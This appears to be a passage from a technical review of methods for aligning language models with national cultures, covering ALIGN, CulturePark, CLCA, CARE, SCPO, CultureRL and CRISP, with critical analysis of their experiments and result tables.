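Liu and colleagues argue that word associations reveal how a culture understands a concept, so training a model on them, even for a word like "mosquito", might change its views on religion or government. They suggest that Americans connect freedom with individual liberty and patriotic symbols, while Chinese speakers connect such ideas more with collective harmony and institutions. Asked to choose between freedom and equality, 77% of Americans pick freedom and 66% of Chinese people pick equality. Training on Chinese associations took Qwen from 83% for freedom to 67% for equality.

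The results for China don't support this theory, though four models are too few to refute it. If it were right, models that learned the associations better should usually move further on the survey, but the opposite happened under both training methods. In SFT, Llama improved much more than Qwen on associations but less than half as much on the survey. In PPO, Llama improved half as much as Qwen at ranking words, yet its survey distance fell by 0.125, the largest drop of all.

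One of the paper's own examples also conflicts with its explanation. The paper notes that Chinese speakers associate death with reincarnation and new life, and suggests that such links helped the model to predict views on life after death. Learning these links should, if anything, have made Qwen more likely to say that it believes in life after death. Training instead cut that probability from 90% to 36%, which was closer to the real Chinese figure of 12%.

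A simpler possibility is that any large amount of Chinese text would have a similar effect. *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (Choenni, Lauscher and Shutova, 2024) used 237 prompts based on the WVS to trace how fine-tuning changes a model's answers to value questions. According to the CLCA paper's summary, training on news or the Bible shifted values but could not reliably steer them towards a chosen culture. ALIGN's gains for both countries suggest better control. But the ALIGN paper reports no comparison with training on Chinese news or on the same associations shuffled among cues, so it can't show that the associations themselves caused the gains.

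People's associations aren't purely local either. The Chinese responses to "prison guard" include American television dramas and Stanford University, presumably because of the prison experiment conducted there.

### The 50 most divisive questions

ALIGN's best-known result comes from the 50 WVS questions on which Chinese and American answers differ most. Before training, Qwen was closer to the Chinese answers than to the American ones on 13 of the 50 questions. After SFT on Chinese word associations, it was closer to the Chinese answers on 25. Llama went from 20 to 24.

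The paper describes this as nearly doubling Qwen's alignment with Chinese values. But an answer can be closer to China's than to the United States' without matching it, and a score of 25 out of 50 means that Qwen no longer leaned toward either country. Choosing a side at random would be expected to give the same score.

The choice of questions also makes China the only alternative to the United States. If Qwen had become more like a secular European on religion, that would have counted as a move towards China. Liu and colleagues did not check whether the trained models also came closer to other countries, such as Japan or Germany, so the result doesn't show whether the models became more Chinese or only less American.

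Many of the questions also overlap. Three of the paper's five examples are about belief in God, heaven and life after death. A model that learned only that most Chinese people are not religious could change its answers to all three. A net change of 12 would be hard to attribute to chance if the questions were independent, but they clearly aren't. Llama's change of 4 could easily be chance.

The examples also suggest that the two models changed in different ways. Qwen's probability of saying it believes in heaven fell from 71% to 18%, which reversed its answer. Llama's fell from 97% to 85%. In all five examples, Llama's most likely answer stayed the same but its confidence fell, which alone can reduce the measured distance.

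SFT on American associations brought Qwen closer to American answers across the full survey, but on the 50 divisive questions it reduced the number on which Qwen was closer to Americans from 30 to 26. This subset is sensitive to changes in answers but is a poor measure of how well a model represents China. The distances over all 221 questions are better evidence of that. By those distances, Chinese training improved Qwen on religion, ethics, politics, trust and security, and made it slightly worse on economic values and corruption.

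### Learning a culture from a model's picture of it

CulturePark and CLCA train on chat models' portrayals of a culture, so if the chat models misunderstand that culture, the training will teach the misunderstanding. ALIGN avoids this objection. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2026) warn in *C-Mining* that when language models expand cultural material, the text drifts back towards dominant Western perspectives in a "self-reinforcing loop". They discuss CultureLLM and CulturePark among the methods that rely on models this way.

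CulturePark's main safeguard is the survey answer in the prompt. The paper shows that without it, Abdul expressed opinions that contradicted those of Arab respondents. As a second safeguard, GPT-4 removed opinions that didn't fit the answer. But both safeguards apply only to the position. The survey shows that Arab respondents value making their parents proud but not why, so GPT-3.5 supplies the reasons. A stereotyped reason would pass GPT-4's check as long as it supported the right answer. And because Abdul speaks for all Arabs, the method, like the survey-trained models, ignores disagreement within a culture.

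CLCA has no survey answer to anchor each conversation, but its developers asked people to check the results. Two people from each country judged the stated intentions in five conversations that had passed GPT-4's filter. They found 87% of the intentions plausible, but only 79% of those that appealed to culture. That second figure was 92% for Japan and 61% for Germany, so GPT-4 had let through many cultural explanations that the German reviewers didn't accept. The reviewers also disagreed, and sometimes one called a conversation excellent while another called it impossible for the culture. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the data may contain stereotypes and caricatures, and say that a much larger study is needed.

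The researchers can also cite the survey results, because a model that learned only Western misconceptions should not have moved closer to real Japanese and Mexican answers. That is a good reply, but the test was not fully independent of the training data. The prompts described each country using the Inglehart-Welzel map, which is based on WVS answers. Some of the gain may therefore come from survey findings in the prompts rather than from what Llama knew about the countries.

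Simulated conversations can still help despite this objection. CLCA trains a small model on conversations from a larger one, which may have learned more about Mexico. CultureSPA's results suggest that even a model trained on its own output can learn to use knowledge that rarely appeared in its answers before. But simulation can't correct a mistake that the writing model and the judging model share. Such mistakes are most likely for cultures with little written about them online, and neither method has been seriously tested on those cultures. Li and colleagues say that their models mostly cover well-documented cultures, and CLCA's five countries all have plenty of data.

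Zeng and colleagues try to break the loop by choosing topics without a language model's judgement. Their program converts Wikipedia articles in several languages into numerical representations of meaning, then looks for groups of similar articles that come almost entirely from one language. Articles about the Chinese concept of *jianghu*, a social and moral world outside ordinary society, can form such a group because the concept has no close equivalent elsewhere. Training on the resulting data raised scores on a hard test of cultural knowledge by 6 points. But a chat model such as Qwen3-235B still writes the training examples, so its misconceptions can enter the data.

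### Dependence on chat models

| Method | Starting model | Training text | Judge | Training objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturePark | GPT-3.5, or Llama 2 70B in a smaller test | GPT-3.5's conversations, built around real survey answers | GPT-4 | SFT |
| CLCA | Seven chat models | GPT-4's scenarios and Llama 3.1 70B's conversations | GPT-4 | SFT |
| ALIGN | Two chat models | Native speakers' word associations | None | SFT, or PPO with a formula as the reward |

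ALIGN depends least on chat models for its data, but it still fine-tunes two of them. Before this fine-tuning, Qwen's answers were closer to American than to Chinese answers on 37 of the 50 divisive questions, even though a Chinese company had built it and the researchers asked in Chinese. Fine-tuning on word associations had to counteract the effects of whatever earlier training had produced that lean.

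The researchers also limited how much training could change the models. In early experiments, updating all of a model's weights made it worse at answering general questions, so they used LoRA adapters for SFT instead. PPO included the usual penalty for departing from a reference model. Both choices preserve useful abilities, but they may also preserve values from the original chat training. Repeating the experiment with the base versions of Llama and Qwen would show how much effect the associations have without that influence.

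## Preference tuning with native speakers' ratings in CARE

CulturePark and CLCA used GPT-4 to judge which material was good enough to train on. In *CARE*, Guo, Naous and colleagues (2025) instead had native speakers of Chinese, Arabic and Japanese judge the material, and used their ratings for preference tuning. According to *Do Large Language Models Know Folktales?* (2025), researchers have studied the effect of preference learning on cultural awareness less than that of pre-training or SFT.

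### Questions, answers and raters

CARE has 3,490 questions, which cover Chinese, Arab and Japanese culture and, for comparison, some other countries. It also has about 31,700 rated answers, roughly nine per question. Some questions came from existing datasets, and native speakers wrote the others. Most of the answers came from nine models already tuned as chat assistants. A small group of native speakers rated each answer from 1 to 10 for how well it fitted their culture. The Chinese and Arabic raters were university students, and the Japanese raters were working graduates with experience abroad.

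The questions fall into five categories: entities, opinions, social norms, common sense and literacy. One opinion question asks whether Chinese people like stinky tofu. Another question asks whether the time on a Chinese cinema ticket is when the film starts or when the trailers start.

Guo and colleagues left out highly sensitive topics, such as whether security concerns about the niqab are justified, because people within a culture disagree about them. CARE therefore mainly covers shared customs and knowledge, so a higher score on it is little evidence that a model's answers have moved closer to a country's answers on the World Values Survey.

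For each culture, CARE kept 150 questions for testing, 30 from each category. That left 1,513 questions in Chinese, 644 in Arabic and 757 in Japanese for training.

### From one question to a DPO update

One question asks what the Chinese word *laowai* means when people use it for foreigners. Chat models often answer that it is disrespectful, although it is usually neutral. Suppose nine answers get ratings from 2 to 9. The answer rated 9 explains that the word is neutral, and the one rated 2 calls it an insult.

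Guo and colleagues pair the highest-rated answer with the lowest-rated one and don't train on the other seven. The pair also doesn't record how far apart the ratings were, so at the start of training DPO would give a pair rated 4 and 3 the same weight as one with a larger gap.

Each update makes the "neutral" answer more probable and the "insult" answer less probable. After training, the model is more likely to call *laowai* neutral, and perhaps less likely to call other words for foreigners insulting. But the pair contains no information about any other Chinese word.

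### Results in three languages

Guo and colleagues tuned four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 10 by comparing it with a person's reference answer. The table shows average scores before and after DPO on CARE.

| Model | Chinese, before | Chinese, after | Arabic, before | Arabic, after | Japanese, before | Japanese, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
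| Gemma 2 9B | 6.49 | 6.89 | 5.33 | 5.84 | 5.09 | 5.28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.78 | 4.88 | 3.30 | 3.86 | 2.63 | 3.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 7.28 | 7.61 | 4.61 | 5.06 | 3.78 | 3.97 |
| Mistral 7B | 3.53 | 3.61 | 2.11 | 2.38 | 2.34 | 2.35 |

Scores rose in all 12 combinations of model and culture tested. In every language, Llama gained the most and Mistral the least. Llama's score rose 29% in Chinese, while Mistral's barely changed in Chinese or Japanese.

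Guo and colleagues also tried SimPO and KTO, which trains on separate answers marked good or bad. They found that both worked about as well as DPO, though individual results varied. KTO raised Gemma's Arabic score to 6.39, and its lead over DPO was slightly larger than DPO's gain over the original model.

SFT on CARE worked much less well than preference tuning and lowered scores in seven of the 12 combinations. Gemma's Japanese score, for example, fell from 5.09 to 3.49. SFT on a Japanese version of Alpaca lowered it just as much, so the cause is probably the use of SFT on a finished chat model rather than CARE's answers.

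### Bringing out knowledge

Guo and colleagues conclude that preference tuning brings out cultural knowledge a model already has but can't supply knowledge it lacks. The mathematics of DPO gives some reason to expect this, since the ideal tuned model only changes the probabilities of responses the reference model could already write.

CARE's claim that models with stronger initial performance benefit more is harder to defend. Mistral started only a quarter of a point below Llama in Chinese, yet Llama gained more than ten times as much. Llama also gained more than Qwen and Gemma in every language despite starting lower. Across the 12 combinations of model and language, the correlation between starting score and gain is only about 0.1.

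The results by category support the conclusion better. Averaged over all models and cultures, scores rose by 0.58 for common sense and 0.51 for opinions, but by only 0.29 for entities and 0.17 for literacy. A model needs little specialist knowledge to improve its answer about stinky tofu by explaining that some people love it and others don't, but to explain an obscure term it has to know what the term means.

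Native speakers often lacked specialist knowledge too. Guo and colleagues asked them which questions they could answer without looking anything up. They could answer at least 90% of the common sense questions in each culture, but only 20% of the Arab literacy questions and 17% of the Japanese entity questions. For such questions, a rater's cultural background may be less useful than access to reference works.

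*Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024) describes the first Swallow models, whose developers expanded Llama 2's vocabulary and then continued its pre-training on mostly Japanese text. Guo and colleagues found that continued pre-training of this kind improved answers about Japan far more than CARE did.

However, the amounts of data were very different. One training step for the first Swallow models used about 4 million tokens, whereas CARE had 757 Japanese questions for its entire training run. The comparison shows that a few hundred preference pairs can't replace training on a large amount of Japanese text, but not that preference tuning can never add knowledge.

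A lack of knowledge can't be the whole reason that Mistral improved so little. Prompting the original model to reason step by step raised its Chinese score from 3.53 to 4.37, a gain about ten times as large as CARE's. The model evidently contained more knowledge about China than its usual answers showed, and preference tuning failed to bring that knowledge out.

Prompting sometimes did better than tuning on CARE for stronger models too. Asking the original Qwen model to play a role raised its Chinese score to 7.94, compared with 7.61 after tuning.

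### Native ratings and general preferences

To test whether cultural data mattered, Guo and colleagues also tuned the models on translations of two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and OpenOrca. Models tuned on CARE beat those tuned on OpenOrca in all 12 combinations. UltraFeedback, whose ratings came from GPT-4, did better against CARE than OpenOrca did. The table compares final scores in the two languages for which the researchers had a translation.

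| Model | Arabic, UltraFeedback | Arabic, CARE | Chinese, UltraFeedback | Chinese, CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 5.77 | 5.84 | 6.38 | 6.89 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.88 | 3.86 | 4.16 | 4.88 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 4.85 | 5.06 | 7.55 | 7.61 |
| Mistral 7B | 2.22 | 2.38 | 3.31 | 3.61 |

CARE did better in seven of the eight comparisons, usually with much less data. In Arabic, the UltraFeedback translation had about 2,000 pairs, while CARE had 644 training questions. The difference was smaller in Chinese, with about 1,700 pairs against 1,513 questions.

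The exception is Llama in Arabic, where UltraFeedback did as well as CARE. UltraFeedback also gave Gemma most of the Arabic gain that CARE did. UltraFeedback wasn't designed to teach Arab culture, so a large part of the improvement on CARE's Arabic test can come from better answers in general, without help from Arab raters.

In Chinese, Llama gained nearly three times as much from CARE as from UltraFeedback, so something about CARE matters. The raters may explain the difference, but CARE's questions and answers also differ from UltraFeedback's. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* cites CARE when it argues that cultural competence often requires native raters, culture-specific tasks or careful supervision. This experiment can't separate the raters' contribution from that of the tasks.

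A closer test used MAPO, a method that takes its preferences from a model's own signals instead of directly from people. With MAPO on CARE's data, Llama scored 4.11 in Arabic and 3.29 in Japanese, both higher than with DPO on the native ratings. But DPO on the native ratings did better in nine of the 12 combinations and never lowered a score, while MAPO lowered three. Native ratings seem to make the gains more dependable, but they aren't necessary for every gain. Having GPT-4 rate the same answers to the same questions would measure the native ratings' contribution more directly.

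A model trained on preference data can also learn to copy features that are common in preferred answers but aren't why people preferred them. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* reports that existing reward models score cultural answers mainly by surface features. DPO has no separate reward model, but it could have a similar problem if the answers native speakers prefer also tend to be longer or better organised.

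### Native, foreign and mixed pairs

CARE includes questions about other countries, so Guo and colleagues could also compare tuning Llama on local culture, foreign cultures or an equal mixture of the two. Each version used 675 pairs in Chinese or 547 in Arabic, so dataset size couldn't explain differences between versions in the same language.

| Language | Training pairs | Local culture | Foreign cultures |
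|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | Native | 4.87 | 4.70 |
| Chinese | Foreign | 4.69 | 4.85 |
| Chinese | Mixed | 4.94 | 4.87 |
| Arabic | Native | 3.51 | 3.40 |
| Arabic | Foreign | 2.98 | 2.71 |
| Arabic | Mixed | 3.54 | 3.12 |

In both languages, models tuned only on foreign pairs scored lower on the local culture than models tuned only on native pairs, and models tuned on a mixture of the two scored highest. Guo and colleagues conclude that geographically diverse data can strengthen cultural awareness.

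The advantage of mixing is very small. If the test used the same 150 questions as before, the mixture beat native pairs by about 11 marks in Chinese and 5 in Arabic, out of a possible 1,500. Mixing did not lower scores on the local culture, even though it halved the number of pairs about it.

The original Llama model scored 3.78 on Chinese culture. Training it on pairs about other countries raised its score by 0.91, more than four fifths of the gain from native pairs. These pairs also did better than the larger set of translated UltraFeedback pairs, which raised the score only to 4.16. Most of CARE's benefit for Llama in Chinese therefore didn't come from facts about China, but may have come from practice at answering cultural questions in natural Chinese, in the way Chinese speakers prefer.

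The Arabic results were different. Training on foreign pairs lowered Llama's score on Arab culture below its original 3.30, and it also gave the lowest scores of any training set on questions about foreign cultures. Learning about the wrong culture can't explain the second result. Either something was wrong with the foreign pairs in Arabic or scores vary a lot between training runs. Repeating the experiment with several random samples of pairs would help to show which.

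### Other tests and another team

To check whether gains on CARE's own questions carry over to other tests, Guo and colleagues tried the tuned models on short-answer questions about culture from BLEnD and multiple-choice questions from INCLUDE. All eight Chinese results improved, by 0.2 to 4.3 percentage points. In Japanese, which BLEnD doesn't cover, the four models gained between 0.2 and 1.2 points on INCLUDE.

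Arabic results ranged from a gain of 1.8 points to a loss of 6.1, and Guo and colleagues identify the Arabic part of INCLUDE as the exception to the general improvement. So tuning on Arabic ratings improved all four models' written answers on CARE but did not reliably help them choose the right answer in another test.

A second team, Liang, Orel and colleagues (2026), found a similar mismatch in *Aligning Cultural Behaviors in Arabic Language Models via Preferences*. They used CARE's Arabic data to tune several models, including Qwen2.5 7B and Jais, a model built for Arabic. They tested the models on 992 multiple-choice questions about appropriate behavior in 22 Arab countries. GPT-4o also rated the models' written answers for cultural appropriateness from 1 to 5. The table shows results in Arabic, using DPO.

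| Model | Multiple choice, before | Multiple choice, after | Written answers, before | Written answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais | 39.4% | 45.6% | 3.40 | 3.36 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 57.6% | 57.6% | 3.89 | 4.21 |

Jais improved at recognising appropriate behavior but not at writing about it, and Qwen did the opposite. Either test alone would have been misleading. Qwen's multiple-choice score did rise in English, from 63.3% to 67.5%, although its training data was in Arabic.

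Liang and colleagues built a much larger dataset, ArabPref, with 31,060 training pairs in English and Arabic. They took descriptions of preferred and discouraged behavior from travel sites and an existing dataset, and had Gemini 2.5 Flash write the pairs. DPO on ArabPref raised Jais's multiple-choice score in Arabic by only 0.8 points, compared with 6.2 for CARE. On written answers, ArabPref did far better, raising Jais's score from 3.40 to 4.24.

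Model strength mattered more than either dataset. GPT-5.4 answered 75.9% of the Arabic questions correctly without any special training, while the best tuned version of Qwen reached 58.7%.

### A small group of raters

Guo and colleagues report high agreement between their raters, but they had removed the topics most likely to divide people. The raters were a few university students, so their agreement can't show whether older or less educated people would prefer the same answers.

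Grouping Arab countries together makes the problem worse. Liang and colleagues criticize CARE's limited coverage of the Arab world and use alcohol to show how much norms vary. In their data, drinking is strictly prohibited in Saudi Arabia and Libya, accepted only in certain venues in Jordan, and treated more liberally in Lebanon. A rater from one of these countries could reasonably mark down an answer that suits another.

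Liang and colleagues used 40 annotators for their own test data, two or three for each country, and nearly all lived in the country they were checking. The annotators rejected about 15% of the original English pairs. Two or three people can't represent a country's range of views, but they can catch errors, such as advice that works in Beirut but would cause offence in Riyadh.

### What CARE takes from chat models

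CARE uses human judges for training but still depends on chat models. It starts from finished chat assistants, which already have whatever preferences their developers gave them. Most of its training text also comes from chat models, so raters mainly choose between answers that such models can already produce.

CARE uses standard preference tuning, usually DPO with a reference model. Using a single ranking for all raters does less harm here than in general preference data, because people rate answers in their own language and the questions avoid major disagreements. If CARE included questions about abortion or the niqab, a single ranking would do as much harm as it does in general preference data.

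GPT-4o scores the answers in the main test, and Guo and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between its scores and native speakers'. The reference answers help, since GPT-4o can check whether an answer agrees with the reference without needing information about the culture. The correlation is good evidence that GPT-4o can tell strong answers from weak ones, but weaker evidence that it can detect a difference of a few hundredths of a point between two training mixtures. In Liang and colleagues' study, GPT-4o's scores had a correlation of just over 0.60 with people's, though that study used a different correlation measure and scale.

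## Reward models for one country's preferences or norms

CARE used a small group's ratings to tune chat models directly. Researchers can also use ratings to train a reward model for one country, and then use it to score new answers from any chat model. The SCPO method does this for seven countries. CultureRL and CRISP use written norms instead of raters, and reward answers that follow those norms.

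### Two datasets of ratings

SCPO's ratings come from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024). In late 2023, the researchers recruited 1,500 English-speaking crowdworkers born in 75 countries. They asked each person to hold six conversations with language models: two on any subject, two about the person's values and two about something controversial in their community. Up to four of 21 models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each answer on a slider scored from 1 to 100.

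People in different regions favored different models. Google's PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher among Africans. But rankings varied a lot between random samples of 100 people, so some of the regional differences may be due to chance. People within a country disagreed too. In the American sample, even the most popular model was someone's first choice only 45% of the time when it was among the answers shown.

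Participants also described in their own words how an AI should behave. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale found that 49% asked for truthfulness, by which some meant citing experts, others presenting every side, and a few stating unpopular views. Latin Americans were about 13 percentage points less likely to ask for it, other things being equal. The researchers tested many values and characteristics without prior hypotheses, so they treat such regional differences as leads for later work.

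*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces Community Alignment, a larger dataset built at Meta. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, compared with 1% in PRISM. PRISM has one rater per prompt, but in Community Alignment at least ten people compared the answers to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how often people disagree about the same choice.

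Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 15,000 people in the same five countries. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose among four answers to each. For most requests, two of the answers leaned towards opposite ends of one axis of the Inglehart-Welzel map, one was balanced, and one was the default answer from Meta's Llama 3.3. In every country, preferences centered on the balanced answers, with many people on either side. By contrast, almost all the English answers from 21 language models leaned towards secular and self-expression values.

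The survey probably overstates how much people differ. Each person saw only about seven requests relevant to each of the two axes. On a scale from 0 to 1, someone who chose at random among the three written answers would score below 0.35 or above 0.65 about a third of the time, so some of the spread in people's scores is noise. The models' scores were less noisy because each model answered every request, and noise doesn't explain why the models all leaned the same way.

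Models' lean away from traditional answers limits what anyone can learn from PRISM. When Zhang and colleagues sampled four answers from a model in the usual way, at least one was traditional only 15% of the time. This rose to 60% when they asked the model to write four answers "that represent diverse values".

They then had GPT-4o choose the answers that best fitted a given value, such as traditional values, and tuned Llama models on its choices. Models tuned on PRISM's original answers expressed the chosen value hardly more often than before, while those tuned on the more varied answers beat their starting models in about 70% to 90% of comparisons. This supports Bhatia and colleagues' finding that preference tuning changes a model's values only when the chosen and rejected answers express different values. One Llama model wrote all the varied answers, so they still reflect how that model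 represents traditional values.

### How SCPO chooses and weights pairs

*Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (Oh, Deepak and colleagues, 2026) introduced SCPO. The paper used PRISM ratings from Chile, South Africa, New Zealand, Australia, Mexico, Israel and Canada, and excluded the United States and Britain, whose preferences it treats as the majority's.

SCPO starts with a general reward model that other developers trained on broad preference data. It then looks for pairs that the model ranks differently from the country's rater. Fine-tuning on all of the country's pairs would devote much of the training to preferences the model already predicts, such as a preference for clear instructions on mowing a lawn.

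Suppose the rater preferred answer $y_+$ to answer $y_-$, and the general model gives them scores $r_+$ and $r_-$. The Bradley-Terry formula turns these scores into the probability that the general model assigns to the rater's choice. SCPO keeps the pair only if that probability is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$p = \frac{e^{r_+}}{e^{r_+} + e^{r_-}} < \tau$$

Each remaining pair gets a weight, which multiplies its contribution to the usual reward-model loss:

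$$W = \min\big(e^{(r_+ - r_-)/\beta},\, 1\big)$$

The temperature $\beta$ controls how quickly the weight falls as disagreement grows. It is unrelated to the penalty $\beta$ in RLHF. The table shows four invented pairs with a temperature of 2.

| Score of preferred answer | Score of rejected answer | Probability of rater's choice | Kept? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0.12 | Yes | 0.37 |
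| 2 | 2.4 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.82 |
| 2.5 | 2 | 0.62 | Only if $\tau$ is above 0.62 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.88 | Only if $\tau$ is above 0.88 | 1 |

In the first pair, the general model gives a much higher score to the answer the rater rejected. The difference in scores is −2, and dividing by 2 gives −1, so the weight is $e^{-1}$, or about 0.37. The second pair, where the disagreement is mild, gets more than twice that weight.

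In one passage of the paper, a pair is "divergent" when the probability of the rater's choice is high. But under the formula, a high probability means that the general model's preference matches the rater's, and pairs with a low probability lose weight.

Oh and colleagues first used a threshold of 0.5, then 0.7 after tuning. At 0.7, SCPO keeps about 58% of the pairs, including some on which the general model mildly agrees with the rater, so it no longer trains only on disagreements.

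### Results in seven countries

The main experiment used a small reward model from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project. The table shows how often each version picked the answer the country's raters preferred, averaged over the seven countries. The last column covers only the pairs the general model got wrong.

| Reward model | All pairs | Pairs the general model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| General model | 58.55% | 0% by definition |
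| Fine-tuned on all the country's pairs | 62.12% | 27.37% |
| Filtering alone | 46.87% | 63.01% |
| Weighting alone | 61.13% | 18.21% |
| SCPO, first settings | 62.72% | 40.57% |
| SCPO, tuned | 63.42% | 28.69% |

Filtering alone did worse than guessing because every pair left in the training data contradicted the general model. The new model therefore learned to reverse that model's choices, including the many that raters agreed with. Adding the weights fixed most of this problem.

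Tuned SCPO beat plain fine-tuning by an average of 1.3 percentage points. The paper's headline gain of up to 7 points comes from Mexico alone, where accuracy rose from 60.93% to 67.65% with the first settings. The reported percentages are consistent with a Mexican test set of 122 pairs, so the gain would be about eight pairs. With the tuned settings, Mexico's accuracy was only 63.39%. The tuned settings scored best when Oh and colleagues tried a range of values on the same evaluation, which probably inflates the average.

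The last column gives a more basic reason for doubt, because tuned SCPO predicted a country's distinctive preferences hardly better than plain fine-tuning did. About half of its small overall advantage came from pairs that the general model had already got right. With its first settings, SCPO did much better on the distinctive pairs and still slightly beat plain fine-tuning overall, so those results are better evidence for the method.

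A control experiment shows that the choice of pairs matters. With the same weighting, a random selection of the same size averaged 60.26%, compared with 63.73% for SCPO's selection. But tuned SCPO lowered the score of a stronger reward model, Tülu 3, from 62.55% to 61.79%, while plain fine-tuning raised it to 62.86%.

Oh and colleagues also tested OpenAssistant versions on GlobalOpinionQA, where average similarity to national opinion rose from 82.99 to 89.68. They included only Chile, Australia, Mexico and Canada, leaving out countries where SCPO had not come first on PRISM, and they gave no result for plain fine-tuning. Australia's score fell slightly, while the other three rose to about 92. These three scores may be so similar because the model scored the answer options more evenly, which raises similarity on this measure, rather than because it learned each country's opinions.

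None of these experiments used the new reward models to train a chat model. Ryan and colleagues found that one reward model's strong biases about countries did not appear in the chat model trained with it, so the new reward models' better predictions may not improve a chat model either.

### Whether strong disagreement is noise

SCPO gives the least weight to the preferences that differ most from the general model's. If that model reflects mostly Western raters, SCPO could downweight the differences that a Chilean or South African reward model should learn.

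Oh and colleagues reply that they use the general model only as a reference point and do not assume it is correct. They think mild disagreements with it tend to reflect real cultural differences, while a strong one is more likely to be a rater's mistake. They also want to avoid training on extreme or harmful preferences in the name of representation. Some of their examples support this, since the answers with the most extreme scores include one that trails off into computer code and a rambling, crudely worded story about a mother who passes out while drinking wine.

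In other examples, the mistake is the general model's. A Canadian asked whether they were too old to start learning Japanese. One answer gave encouragement, and the other was written as if by a 58-year-old who had always wanted to learn a language. The rater sensibly preferred the encouragement, but the general model scored it more than 6 points lower. At a temperature of 1, that pair's weight is about 0.002.

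PRISM's raters gave scores from 1 to 100, which could help distinguish real convictions from careless ratings. But SCPO treats a preference of 94 over 93 like one of 100 over 12 and takes the strength of disagreement entirely from the general model. Having several people rate the same pair would be more useful. If nine out of ten Chileans reject an answer that the general model favors, rater error is an unlikely explanation. Community Alignment's prompts with at least ten raters would allow this test in its five countries.

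Oh and colleagues report that the pairs SCPO emphasizes mostly concern tone, style and depth of explanation, which they interpret as cultural preferences about communication. But all the conversations were in English, including those with Mexicans and Israelis, and PRISM's answers seldom differ much in the values they express. A reward model trained on this data may learn how a country's English-speaking crowdworkers like answers to be written, but little about what people there believe.

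### CultureRL

Survey answers are another source of rewards. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CultureRL*, turned World Values Survey results into statements of a country's norms, then rewarded a chat model for agreeing with them:

1. They chose 62 survey questions on which countries' most common answers differed and which GPT-4o considered closely tied to culture.
2. They sorted the questions by meaning into eight groups, such as religion, gender roles and work.
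3. For each country, they turned the most common answer to each question into a statement. One for Iraq is that adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents.
4. They took 500 training questions per country from CultureLLM's data, without the answers, and matched each one to the closest group of norms. They discarded questions that were far from every group.
5. Qwen2.5 3B, a small chat model, wrote several answers to each question, and GPT-4o-mini compared them with the country's statements in that group.

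An answer earned 1 if it supported at least one norm and −1 if it contradicted any. Refusals and irrelevant answers earned 0. The training algorithm was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $A_i$ more probable and those with a negative one less probable. Suppose four answers earn 1, 1, 0 and −1. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.83, so their $A_i$ values are 0.90, 0.90, −0.30 and −1.51. The refusal, which earned the 0, becomes less probable even though its reward was neutral. CultureRL therefore trains a model both to take a side and to favor a particular one.

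Zhao and colleagues covered nine countries, including Iraq, Bangladesh, Brazil and the United States. They compared CultureRL with SFT on CultureLLM's data, using either a separate model for each country or one model for all nine. The table gives averages over the countries.

| Method | World Values Survey similarity | Distance on Hofstede's survey | Content moderation F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 72.5 | 246 | 41.2 |
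| SFT, separate models | 75.9 | 164 | 42.7 |
| CultureRL, separate models | 79.5 | 120 | 48.3 |
| SFT, one model | 79.5 | 135 | 42.1 |
| CultureRL, one model | 82.8 | 118 | 48.2 |

CultureRL had the better average on all three tests. The World Values Survey result is the least surprising, because the norms came from that survey. Hofstede's survey is more independent, but the original model's distance was near the maximum possible for scores between 0 and 100, so some of the improvement may come from giving more usable survey answers. Like CultureLLM's, the moderation gains may come from giving a definite label more often.

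Zhao and colleagues also had the models answer 100 value-related PRISM questions, and GPT-4o preferred CultureRL's answers to SFT's for most countries. GPT-4o was given each country's norm statements, so it judged the answers by much the same standard as the training reward.

In one example, someone asked whether a person who has cut off their family should still pay for a relative's care or funeral. The model trained on Iraqi norms answered yes, on the grounds that family is very important in Iraq. The SFT model acknowledged the conflict and offered points to consider. By that standard, GPT-4o-mini would reward the first answer, but the second might be more helpful to an Iraqi who had fled an abusive parent.

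The reward seems reasonably accurate by its own standard. GPT-4o-mini agreed with human labels on 81% of 101 training examples. All the examples used Chinese norms, so errors could be more common for the other eight countries.

### CRISP

*CRISP* (Yuan, Ye and colleagues, 2026) covers manners, such as when to open a gift, whereas CultureRL's norms are opinions about family, work or religion. *CRISP* started with 1,636 norms from three existing datasets. GPT and DeepSeek models turned these into 4,192 questions about social situations in 19 cultures, without stating the norm. Model-based checks made sure that a reader could infer the norm from the situation and that the question did not give it away.

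Several language models then answered the questions, and an automatic evaluator scored how well each answer fitted the norm. Yuan and colleagues turned these scores into pairs, dropped ties, and trained reward models of 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters with the Bradley-Terry objective. The reward models' input includes the culture and the situation but not the norm, so they have to learn which behavior suits which setting.

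In one example, someone in Germany receives a farewell gift from colleagues, and the norm is to open it in front of them. General reward models gave a higher score to an answer in which the recipient thanks everyone warmly and saves the gift for later, while CRISP's reward model gave a higher score to opening it at once. The general models may be rewarding polite wording regardless of whether the behavior fits the local norm.

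To test this more widely, Yuan and colleagues generated 16 answers to each question and had each reward model choose the best. On NormCompass, their own test, the answers chosen by CRISP's larger model averaged 3.92 out of 5, compared with 3.60 for random choice and 3.83 for a general reward model with 70 billion parameters. On another test, CultureForest, CRISP's choices scored 60.23, compared with 56.93 for random choice and 55.44 for the 70-billion-parameter model.

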